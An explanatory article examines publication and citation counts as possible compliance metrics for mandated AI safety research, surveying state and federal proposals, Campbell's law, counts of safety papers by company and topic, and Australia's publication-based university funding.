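# Publication and citation counts as measures of mandated AI safety research output

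## Safety research mandates, publication metrics and Campbell's law

A publication count is the number of papers an organisation has produced, and a citation count is the number of times later papers refer to them. Governments and universities have long used both measures of research output to allocate money and jobs.

AI safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or loss of control. The companies that build the most capable systems do some of this work, but they do much more capability research, which is meant to make AI systems do more, perform better or work more cheaply. Some researchers and lawmakers want a binding minimum for the share of research devoted to safety. Mandated safety research is safety research that a law, agreement or binding commitment obliges a developer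 to carry out.

Anyone enforcing a safety research mandate would need a compliance metric, a number used to decide whether a company has met its obligation. A count of published papers is an obvious candidate. No AI regulator has tried it, so most of the evidence on how it would work comes from universities, ministries and conferences, which have decades of experience with research done under pressure to meet such metrics.

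### What a duty to do safety research would be

A duty to test a model before release already requires a company to do some safety work, but only on that model and only as much as the test takes. A research mandate would set an amount of work in advance, and the work could concern systems that nobody has built yet. Its drafters would have to define which work counts and choose a unit to measure it (money, staff time, computing power or papers). The unit matters because a team with a third of a company's staff might use a tenth of its chips.

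The best-known proposal comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in a 25-author paper that first circulated in October 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Under this proposal, a company that spent $9 billion a year on AI research and development would have to spend at least $3 billion of it on such work, regardless of how many papers resulted. The work covered is also broader than safety in the narrow sense. It includes robustness, interpretability (understanding the inner workings of a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as methods to reduce bias and to integrate the values of the many populations that AI will affect.

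To show how little safety work there was, though, the same authors cited an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications were on safety. Publication share is a reasonable measure to cite when nobody outside the companies knows their budgets, but it doesn't mean that 1–3% of the money went to safety. A regulator who checked a budget target against a publication share would be comparing two different quantities.

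Other proposals use computing power. The pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asked companies to commit a quarter of their computing power to safety once models reach a set score on a capability index. ptd based the figure on nuclear power, where, by ptd's reading, 20–30% of a plant's capital cost often goes into safety. The analogy is loose and the post is minor, but it illustrates how little basis there is for any particular percentage.

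### No law appears to set a quantity yet

As of early December 2026, no law or binding agreement appears to require a specific amount of safety research. Such a mandate has only been proposed. American states have instead enacted duties to plan, disclose and report.

California's SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law mainly requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, and it extends whistleblower protections. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the claims. By that description, a developer could comply with a safety research staff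 of almost any size.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which predates the law's final form, the bill that the legislature originally passed would have required reasonable safety and cybersecurity protocols and barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. These duties cover conduct and products, again without a research quota. Illinois's SB 315 appears to follow the same pattern of frameworks, reports and audits.

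The sponsors of the three state laws have since asked for more. In the California Senate press release *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they urged the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification. Such a pact would need a way to tell when safety research had caught up, which is harder to measure than a minimum share.

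Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. By December, it had three serious bills before it. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would also have developers publish information, write risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft with similar duties, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists as tests, safety plans, public reports and outside evaluators. None of these summaries mentions a minimum amount of research. Six AI and chip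 companies signed a commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026, but *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, criticized it for being voluntary and nonbinding.

State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, a California bill, is the closest thing to a real mandate. It would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW gave no percentage and did not explain how anyone would measure it, though the word "investments" suggests money. The article describes the bill as already introduced, but the headline says that is still to come. The headline is probably right, since legislators could not propose new bills until they returned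 to Sacramento on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. At an October hearing on SB 53, the committee chair promised a comprehensive package for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

Under Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of November 2026, developers would disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that use. This would cap one form of capability research, but a company could stay under the cap without doing any safety research. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the plan but warns that the eventual law must define AI research so that companies cannot "relabel their way around" it. A required minimum of safety research would have the same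 weakness, except that companies would want to move work into the regulated category instead of out of it.

### Why a regulator would reach for papers

If a bill like Becker's passed with a percentage in it, spending would be the natural thing to check, but it is hard to verify from outside the company. When an engineer trains a model in the morning and tests its refusals in the afternoon, someone inside the company decides how to divide the salary between the two. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball defines AI research spending as expenditures "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and development. That is about as precise as a law can be, but the company's accountants would still decide which expenditures qualify. Separating safety spending from the rest would require a second judgement of the same kind.

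Computing power leaves better records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed regular reports, verified by third-party auditors, on how a company divides its computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and customer service. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how companies might log every workload. They concluded that their baseline method would not hold up once companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. This still requires a line between capability research and everything else, and they discussed where to draw it in a separate supplement.

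Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they audit so that those companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters.

Despite these problems, papers have advantages as a measure. They are public, so a regulator can count them without the company's cooperation or access to its internal records. Each paper carries a date and lists its authors and their employers. Databases already index papers, so a clerk can count a year's output in an afternoon. Papers are also harder to fabricate than internal spending figures, which a company can change in private, because they present methods and results that other people may try to repeat. Counting papers may be a reasonable choice for a regulator with a small staff and a statutory deadline, and it would produce evidence the regulator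 could show a court.

### The metrics and how they work

A **publication count** is the number of papers credited to an organisation. Whole counting gives full credit to every organisation with an author on the paper, while fractional counting divides one credit equally among them. A company that publishes four safety papers of its own in a year and six jointly with one university each has a whole count of 10 and a fractional count of 7, because each joint paper adds half a credit. Under whole counting, a company can raise its total with little work by joining other people's papers. An employee who contributes a little to twenty university papers adds twenty to the company's whole count, but at most ten to its fractional count.

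**Normalised citation impact** is a paper's citations divided by the average for papers of the same field and year. This adjusts for some fields citing far more than others and for older papers having had longer to collect citations. A paper with 12 citations scores 1.5 if the average for its field and year is 8, but 0.5 if it is classified in a field where the average is 24. A developer with any say in the classification therefore has an incentive to place its safety papers in a small field with a low average. The mean score is also unstable when there are only a few papers. Three papers that score 0, 0.5 and 4 have a mean of 1.5, although two of them were cited less than average. The measure is also hard to use for a yearly obligation, because a paper published three months ago has hardly any citations to normalise.

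**Venue acceptance** is a paper's acceptance by a peer-reviewed conference or journal, used as a sign of quality. If a company submits 20 safety papers and reviewers accept 6, the regulator counts 6. The advantage is that people outside the company judge the papers. But authors can resubmit rejected papers. If a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each venue and the decisions are independent, it has a 68% chance of being accepted within four attempts.

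Publication and citation metrics track how much a company publishes and how other researchers respond to it. They don't measure whether the work reduced any risk, so a regulator who uses them is assuming that research that scores well also reduces risk.

### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the classic account of how relying on such measures goes wrong. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), an earlier version of which he presented at a conference in Hungary in 1974, he proposed what he called "pessimistic laws". He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to falsify it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers combined these two claims and called them Campbell's law.

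His clearest case came from schools in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors were paid according to how much each child's score rose on an achievement test, and they taught the children the answers to items on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, they replied, correctly, that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators of what pupils knew under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value once the scores became the aim of the teaching.

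The mechanism starts with an indicator that tracks a goal fairly well. For example, children who know more get higher test scores, and nobody has a reason to manipulate the scores. Then someone ties pay or punishment to the scores. The people held accountable start doing whatever raises scores with the least effort, and teaching a child twenty answers takes far less time and effort than teaching the child to read. Scores tracked knowledge because teachers were trying to impart knowledge, so the correlation fades as teachers stop trying to do that.

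Publication targets can distort research without anyone breaking a rule. Campbell cited an example from the literature on central planning, in which Soviet factories made their heaviest nails when planners set targets by weight and their smallest when planners set them by number. A publication count is a target by number, and researchers can raise it by salami-slicing, which means dividing one study into several papers. Campbell also described police forces that improved their crime figures by downgrading offences to less serious classifications. Researchers can similarly relabel existing work by reporting it under a rewarded category without changing it.

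Campbell described his evidence for the law as "predominantly anecdotal" and limited his claim to the United States, though he suspected that the problem was universal. He also named indicators that seemed relatively immune, among them the census and the cost-of-living index. The law therefore gives the direction of the effect that pressure has on an indicator, but not its size, which depends on the indicator, the stakes and who is watching. Estimating the size requires evidence from actual cases.

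Opponents of standardised testing have long cited Campbell's law as a reason to give up high-stakes tests. Nonpartisan Education's *Campbell’s Law is like Campbell’s Soup* (2013) objects that the pressure would move to whatever replaced the tests. It says that teachers who grade their own pupils also report overwhelming pressure to grade generously, and that cheating in ordinary classwork is widespread. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, reads Campbell as wanting to keep measuring while taking concrete steps to reduce manipulation. Campbell's text supports that reading. He recommended institutions like the outside evaluator in Texarkana and favoured using several imperfect indicators together, though he acknowledged that another scholar doubted whether this would help. The objection that pressure would move to the replacement measure also applies fairly well to AI companies.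 If a regulator went back to spending figures instead of counting papers, a company would have just as much reason to distort those figures, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

### A company of 1,000 researchers

Publication counts can overstate how much of a company's research is on safety. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each write half a paper a year, for 500 papers in total. Of these, 50 are on safety and, for simplicity, the other 450 are all on capabilities. The company publishes 80% of the safety papers, because they reveal few trade secrets and make it look responsible, but only 20% of the capability papers. The public therefore sees 40 safety papers and 90 capability papers, so safety makes up 31% of the company's published papers, although it is only 10% of its research.

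If a law required one third of the company's published papers to be on safety, the company would be three percentage points short and would have several easy ways to close the gap.

| What the company does | Published safety papers | All published papers | Safety share of papers | Safety share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 130 | 31% | 10% |
| Relabels 4 capability papers as safety papers | 44 | 130 | 34% | 10% |
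| Withholds 10 capability papers | 40 | 120 | 33% | 10% |
| Splits every safety paper in two | 80 | 170 | 47% | 10% |

Relabelling four papers requires some rewording of their abstracts. Withholding ten capability papers brings the share to exactly one third, and the company may have preferred to keep those results from competitors anyway. Splitting is the most powerful of these moves, and dividing just five of the 40 safety papers in two gives 45 out of 135, also one third. The safety research itself, done by 100 people, is the same in every row.

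The company could also comply honestly by moving staff to safety research. At these publication rates, it would meet the paper target with 112 safety researchers, about 11% of its research staff, so twelve people would have to change jobs. If the law had required one third of the research effort to go to safety, the company would need 334 safety researchers and would have to move 234 people.

Most of the distortion, then, comes from the difference between the two publication rates and exists before anyone games the count. If the company published 20% of everything, the count would give 10 safety papers out of 100, which would be exactly right. If it kept safety findings secret, for example because they described ways to misuse its models, the count would be too low. A regulator could easily correct for this if it knew how many papers the company wrote but did not publish, but only the company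 has that number.

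## What existing counts of AI safety papers show

Several researchers have counted AI safety papers, mostly to find out what the field was working on. No company stood to gain or lose from the results, so the counts give a fair idea of what a regulator would find on the first day of a mandate, before anyone had split one paper into several or reworded an abstract to meet it. The counts differ widely, mostly because the researchers used different counting rules, which a statute would have to specify.

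### Safety's share of conference papers

One count from 2026 covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, except those at NeurIPS 2026. A language model used the titles and abstracts of these 55,794 papers to sort them into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The AI safety class, which is for work on misalignment and on frontier models, contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

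Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did something similar with 69,290 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues: the same three conferences, another on AI in general, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. To measure how often safety research deals with racial harm, they first had to decide which papers were about safety. They counted 2,182 safety papers, of which only 8 mentioned race at all.

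| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten venues (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021–2022 | 79 (0.8%) | 126 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%, without NeurIPS) | not covered |

The two series are close, but they are not independent. They use the same four classes under nearly the same names, and both rely on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. About 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the three conferences in the other count.

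The two counts also differ in which papers they include, despite their similar totals. In the three-conference count, the largest safety topic in 2020–2022 was adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. In Silva and Oduro's count, more than half of the safety papers of 2020 were about interpretability and understanding models. The counts included only 26 and 34 safety papers that year, so a few decisions about what to include could produce such a difference. A single company's yearly output of safety papers would often be no larger, so a few such decisions could also determine whether it had complied.

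Both counts show growth since 2023, but little of it comes from the organisations usually associated with AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to an established safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with a retrievable full text did. Many more researchers without such links now write papers that a classifier labels as safety work.

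Some of these researchers may be doing the same kind of work as before on a different kind of model. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on adversarial robustness counts as safety if it studies a large language model, but as reliability if it studies a narrow image classifier. When researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, their robustness papers began to count as safety. Neither count separates this effect from a real change in what researchers care about.

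At this rate, a quota set as a fixed percentage would soon be out of date. If lawmakers had used the 2023 figures to set a quota of 3%, it would have been twice the field's average. By 2025 the average had risen to about twice that quota without any mandate, so a company could have complied while publishing about half the average share of safety papers.

The four largest topics are interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Together they account for 1,698 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, or 73%, and interpretability alone accounts for 657. Only nine papers are about control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour, and three are about biological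 risks. Silva and Oduro found a similar imbalance. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together made up 28 of the safety papers they counted, or 1.3%.

Neither count includes workshop papers, preprints, company reports or blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears, so the low numbers for control don't show that hardly anyone works on it. But a regulator who accepted only conference papers would reproduce the imbalance. A company whose safety staff worked mainly on control might do a lot of useful research and get very little credit for it, while a company of the same size that specialised in interpretability would find the mandate easy to meet.

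### What counts as safety

Silva and Oduro deliberately define safety research narrowly, as work that tries to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They took this definition from the companies' own safety frameworks because the companies use it to decide when to act.

To see how much the choice of definition mattered, Silva and Oduro compared their labels with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, whose broader definition of safety included robustness, uncertainty measurement and formal verification. The two datasets shared 4,317 papers. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's classifier labelled only 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. Some of the papers in the general group used safety vocabulary in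 another sense. For example, a paper on "conservative" reinforcement learning is about cautious estimates. Agreement on ethics was much higher, at 81.1%.

For a company with a similar mix of papers, 100 safety papers under the broad definition would shrink to about 27 under the narrow one. If the quota were 50 papers, the company would have published twice as many as required under the broad definition, but little more than half under the narrow one. Neither definition is wrong. Robustness research does prevent accidents, and older research agendas list it as safety. But if a statute required "AI safety research" without defining it, whoever wrote the classifier's instructions could change the count by a factor of almost four.

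Even with a careful definition, researchers must decide how to classify particular kinds of paper. Silva and Oduro classified methods for training a model without exposing private data as ethics, but attacks that extract such data from a language model as safety. They counted interpretability work as safety, even on toy models, if it gave general insight into how models work, but counted explanations meant for people affected by a decision as ethics. These choices are sensible, but different ones could have been too, and under a mandate someone would stand to gain money from each.

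The count also depends on how much of a paper must be about safety. Silva and Oduro first included 3,172 safety papers. They then classified safety in each paper as a side note, a goal on a par with others or the main goal, and removed the papers where it was a side note. This cut the count by nearly a third, to 2,182.

It was also the least reliable of their labels. When they had a second language model from a different developer repeat the work on a sample, the two models agreed on this test for 85% of papers. Most papers pass the test, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.46. Another measure, which is less distorted by lopsided labels, was 0.79. Where the models disagreed, a human reviewer agreed with the original label in 29 of 34 cases, which is reassuring, although the reviewer was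 one of the two authors. For a company with 40 papers under review, 85% agreement would mean that changing the model reversed about six decisions.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much wider definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They counted all research on "safety and reliability", before or after a product's release, including bias, privacy, misinformation and policy. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Roughly half had words such as "risk", "alignment", "evaluation" or "testing" in their titles or abstracts. A language model then read those papers and rejected about two thirds of them. The final count was 1,178 papers, or 12% of the total.

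A regulator who used only the keyword search, the easiest method, would have found that about half of all generative AI research was on safety and reliability. The keywords are too common to single out safety research, because nearly every paper that introduces a model also evaluates it.

Citations can also be used to decide which papers count as AI safety research. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out those that were clearly about safety, which left about 3,000. This method finds papers that don't use the expected vocabulary, but it favours authors who cite the established safety literature and under-represents work published only as blog posts.

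Older figures for the whole field are hard to reconcile with any of these counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, put safety at 2% of AI research in 2017–2022, which is within the 1–3% range that Bengio and colleagues cited. The three-conference count gives 114 safety papers out of 16,042 for 2019–2022, or 0.7%, and Silva and Oduro's figures for 2020–2022 also give 0.7%. The Observatory's figure could be almost three times as high because it covers AI research as a whole or because it uses its own definition of safety.

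### Which company gets the credit

For a compliance metric, the number of papers credited to each company matters more than the field's share. In the three-conference count, Google DeepMind has 42 safety papers if each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, and 107 if each is credited to every organisation with an author on it. Under the second rule, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51.

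The 65 papers that make up the difference are ones that Google DeepMind's staff contributed to but others led. Company researchers often mentor people outside the company or write papers with them. The first rule, which counts only papers the company led, would give it no credit for this help, although it may be some of the most useful it can give. The second rule, whole counting, gives full credit for such help however small it was.

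The ranking also reflects some smaller decisions. Under the leadership rule, MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, ranks first with 48 papers, and the Quebec research institute Mila ranks second with 46. The count credited fellowship programmes even when a paper mentioned them only in its acknowledgements. The classifier's rule for naming a non-corporate organisation as leader was deliberately loose, so Mila received credit for some papers because one of its members was a co-author or mentor, while companies in the same position received none. The count also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

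Strauss and colleagues counted papers both whole and fractionally, and their fractional count divided each paper's credit by author instead of equally among organisations. The five companies in their study (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had 383 safety and reliability papers under whole counting and 255 under fractional counting, a drop of one third. The count of their other papers also fell, so the share of their generative AI papers that concerned safety and reliability changed little, from 15% to 17%. The crediting rule would therefore matter much more for a quota set as a number of papers than for one set as a percentage, at least while companies collaborate about as much on safety as on other research.

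The published tables list 2,157 papers in the row for all of the companies' generative AI research, but the numbers add up to the reported total of 9,439 only if that row excludes the safety papers. Dividing 383 by 2,157 therefore overstates the safety share, at 18%.

Regulators would also have to decide which research units count as part of a company. Strauss and colleagues combined Google with DeepMind. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) left out Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

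### From 61 papers to 80

Delaney and colleagues' study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how people count papers by hand. They looked for papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident, and included a paper if Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had posted it on the company's website or employed its first author. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024.

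The first version of IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counted 61 papers, but the correct number is 80. A programming error had excluded relevant papers from a preprint server, so the count missed almost a quarter of the total. The authors found the error, apologised and finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024. Their published code and list of papers made the mistake easier to trace. The summary page on IAPS's website still gives the old figure.

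The corrected list was still incomplete. In the forum discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research*, a reader familiar with the interpretability literature said the list missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on the subject. The authors explained that most of those papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. They declined to add them because correcting the list for only one company would have been inconsistent. That is a good rule for a study, but a company fined under a mandate because the count missed its papers would probably appeal.

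The same reader asked why some research updates from Anthropic counted as papers when comparable posts by Google DeepMind's researchers did not. Anthropic's website had called its updates papers, and the authors preferred to let each company decide what a paper was. This avoided a dispute when nothing depended on the count, but under a quota it would let companies decide which of their own publications count.

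Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways to train models with human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. One was about model organisms, and none were about control or risks from interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues also considered which topics companies had their own reasons to pursue. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. A company could fill much of a quota with papers on this topic that it would have written anyway. Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the outset to progress slowly without outside funding.

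Databases don't remove the need for this sort of manual work. OpenAlex, the open research index that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect them from the company's website. Their data also lacked the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions. OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research was 17,709 citations, so this one faulty record left out a number equal to nearly three quarters of that total.

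The ranking of companies can also change if someone first selects the papers worth counting. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. Anthropic ranks first in this list but last of the three leading companies in the count of conference papers by affiliation. The two counts cover different periods, and Arb Research picked its examples by hand, so neither ranking shows that the other is wrong.

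### What companies leave unpublished

All of these studies count what companies chose to release. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to estimate safety's share of three companies' research from the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers on the companies' websites. A language model estimated how likely each title was to be about safety, and Finke fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

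Finke said the result accurately measured something whose connection to the question of interest was doubtful, which seems about right. One reader pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate site for Anthropic's alignment team, where the company publishes many of its safety posts. Finke agreed to add it in a second version. Until the site is included, the falling share could simply mean that Anthropic moved its safety posts to another site. It could also mean, as Finke suggested, that the people who build Anthropic's products had started to publish more.

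The items weren't comparable either. A post on a company's front page may announce a year's work by a large team, while an entry in Google DeepMind's index may be a short paper by two people. Finke counted each as one item and acknowledged that this was the analysis's biggest fault. Weighting items by their number of authors would help a little, although it is easy to add authors to a paper.

A commenter raised another objection, which better data collection wouldn't answer. They argued that the important figure is safety's share of the research on frontier language models, and that companies publish very little of their capability research on those models. Finke had assumed that companies would at least publish successful results after six months or so, but the commenter replied that they rarely do. The invented company with 1,000 researchers had the same gap between its two publication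 rates.

Google DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which it can publish freely. These papers lower safety's share of its published output. Two companies that divided their language model research in the same way could therefore have very different safety shares of their published papers, with a lower share for the one that also did biology.

Some evidence suggests that companies have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI publications fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of the organisations they followed, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report by Heikkilä and Morris that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. They also suggest that its output may have fallen because DeepMind, once a research laboratory, now builds Gemini, Google's main AI product. If the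 missing papers are mostly about capabilities, the share of Google DeepMind's papers that are about safety will have risen without any additional safety research.

But companies withhold safety research too. Finke mentions, second-hand, that some safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to be finding it harder to get resources or permission to publish. Delaney and colleagues list several respectable reasons for keeping such work private. Describing a defence in detail can help people get around it. Some safety techniques also make a model more useful, so publishing them would help competitors or foreign governments. Writing a paper also takes time that a busy team may not want to give up.

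These reasons apply more to some topics than to others. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability results are fairly harmless to publish, while some robustness research is safer to keep private because it would show attackers what to try. Interpretability may therefore make up a large share of the public record partly because companies are willing to release it. A publication quota would add to this skew by rewarding companies for moving staff from defences they can't describe publicly to topics they can. In some cases it would also reward them for publishing work that should stay secret.

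### Grades instead of counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considers published research but does not reduce it to a paper count. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator, "Technical AI Safety Research", covers whether a company publishes research relevant to extreme risks, such as work on interpretability, overseeing systems that outperform their overseers, or testing for dangerous capabilities. It is in the Existential Safety domain, along with indicators for the company's strategy, its internal monitoring of models and its support for outside researchers.

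The institute starts with a list of safety research that AILabWatch, an independent tracking project, last updated in September 2025. It adds later publications and the companies that AILabWatch didn't cover. A panel of seven experts then reviews the material, with each expert grading only the domains they know. Each panellist gives a company one letter grade for the whole domain, and the institute averages the grades. The institute doesn't set weights for the indicators, so a panellist can treat a company's research as decisive or nearly ignore it.

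In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for Existential Safety, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. These grades are much harsher than a citation count would suggest. Strauss and colleagues found that each of the three leading companies had far more citations for its safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The panel was judging more than research, since a company can publish excellent papers and still have no credible plan for controlling a system more capable than people. But panellists also questioned the research, specifically the reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning, on the grounds that "detection is not prevention". Interpretability is the largest topic in both conference counts, and every paper on it would count fully towards a publication quota.

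The separate indicator for supporting outside researchers also deals with a problem that the crediting rules handle badly. It lets a company get recognition for giving university researchers money, advice or access to its models without putting an employee's name on the paper.

The panel's discretion would help a regulator by discouraging companies from splitting papers in two, since they can't work out how many extra papers would raise their grades. But it would also prevent a company that wanted to comply from finding out in advance how much research was enough. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which is fine for a report card, but a company facing a penalty would want to know who had failed it and why.

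The panel does not avoid the problem of selective publication either. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor practice from poor transparency. It sends companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it in 2026, so the panellists had to rely on public material for those four.

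## Australia: university funding by number of publications

Australian universities, unlike the AI companies in those studies, stood to gain or lose money based on their publication counts. In 1995 the federal government began dividing part of their research funding by the number of publications each had produced, regardless of quality. Researchers still disagree about whether this harmed Australian science.

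### What a publication was worth

The government funded university research in two ways. Two research councils awarded project grants after peer review, and the education department used a formula to divide a smaller sum, about 5% of the universities' block operating grants. Linda Butler of the Australian National University examined the policy in several studies. According to one of them, *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (Butler, 2004), the formula at first used only each university's external research income. In 1995 the government added publications and numbers of research students.

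Publications never had much weight in university funding. In 1996 they determined 12.5% of the main scheme, the A$218.6 million Research Quantum, while outside income determined 82.5%. They also slightly affected how postgraduate awards were divided. Butler calculated what each publication was worth to a university by dividing the money tied to publications by the number of publications.

| Funding year | Money tied to publications | Publications (weighted) | Value of one |
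|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A$32.1 million | 42,259 | A$761 |
| 2000 | A$26.6 million | 24,390 | A$1,089 |
| 2002 | A$88.9 million | 26,877 | A$3,307 |

The value of a publication rose at first because fewer types counted. Universities had reported eight types for 1993 and 22 for 1994. After a sample audit, the government kept only four: books, book chapters, refereed journal articles and refereed conference papers. A book counted as five publications and each of the others as one. The value then tripled because the government moved more of its existing research funding into the formula from 2001.

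The total funding was fixed each year, so a university gained money only by increasing its output faster than the others. If every university had published 10% more, each would have received the same amount as before, and a university whose output stayed the same while the others' grew would have lost money. Universities therefore always had a reason to publish more. A quota for AI companies would work differently, because a company that had met it would gain nothing from another paper.

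The formula paid universities, but Butler (2003) reported in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many of them passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, whose publications had earned it. Researchers at those universities could therefore have a direct interest in the number of publications, although grant committees and promotion panels applied their own standards.

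Outside auditors checked universities' publication claims. They accepted any journal indexed by the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), a company that tracked citations in leading journals, but universities had to prove that other journals used peer review. This gave academics a reason to publish papers they would have written anyway in indexed journals, so some of the later growth in indexed papers may not reflect more research. Central Queensland University told the government that collecting and verifying its publications cost more than it earned from them.

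### Butler's evidence

*Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reports that Australia's share of the papers in ISI's Science Citation Index rose by 25% in a decade. The share rose from 2.2% to nearly 2.8% of the world total, according to *The performance of Australian science* (LabOnline, 2001), a news report on Butler's earlier monograph. Meanwhile, Australia fell from sixth place in 1988 to tenth by 1993 in a ranking of 11 developed countries by citation impact, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. Butler concluded that the main cause of these trends was a growing culture of evaluation, in which universities received money and distributed it internally based on publication counts.

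To find out where the additional papers were published, Butler sorted the indexed journals into quarters by the average number of citations their papers received. She tracked Australian universities' share of the papers in each quarter from 1981 to 2000, using overlapping five-year periods.

| Journals, by citations per paper | Change in universities' share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in universities' share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
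|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

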